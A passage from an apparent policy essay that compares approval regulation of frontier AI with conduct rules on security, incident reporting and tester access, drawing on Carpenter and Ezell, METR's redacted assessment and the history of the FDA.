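Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, along with the difficulty of enforcing strict tests and restrictions, was perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for frontier AI. Testers have since gained more access and better methods, but their tests still cannot reliably show that a model is safe, which a regulator would need to know before approving it.

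Rules on company conduct can work with much cruder measurements, because an inspector can check what the company did without predicting what the model will do.

| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can copy the model, and whether hired experts can steal it | How much protection is enough |
| Incident reporting | Whether the company reported on time | Whether it noticed the incident |
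| Access for testers | Which models, records and tools the testers received | Whether their tests find the danger |

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. A law on access could go further and require companies to give the government the full version, without settling how to measure the acceleration.

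Conduct rules can still fail if companies comply only on paper, like the Surat factories that installed pollution control equipment but did not run it properly. An AI company could give testers access to a model in a form that conceals its abilities. The right level of security also depends on how dangerous the model is, so regulators still need some measurement of capabilities, but they can tolerate larger errors than under an approval rule. If officials overestimate a model's danger, a security rule makes the developer spend more on protection, whereas an approval rule could keep a useful product off the market.

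Carpenter and Ezell see lighter rules as a way to learn what stronger ones would require. The FDA's powers developed this way. The federal government gained the power to remove dangerous drugs from the market in 1906 and began reviewing new drugs before sale in the 1930s. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Advances in pharmacology and statistics made the later steps possible, and crises helped prompt them. Carpenter and Ezell caution that this gradual approach may not suit AI, because the most severe harms could be hard to recover from.
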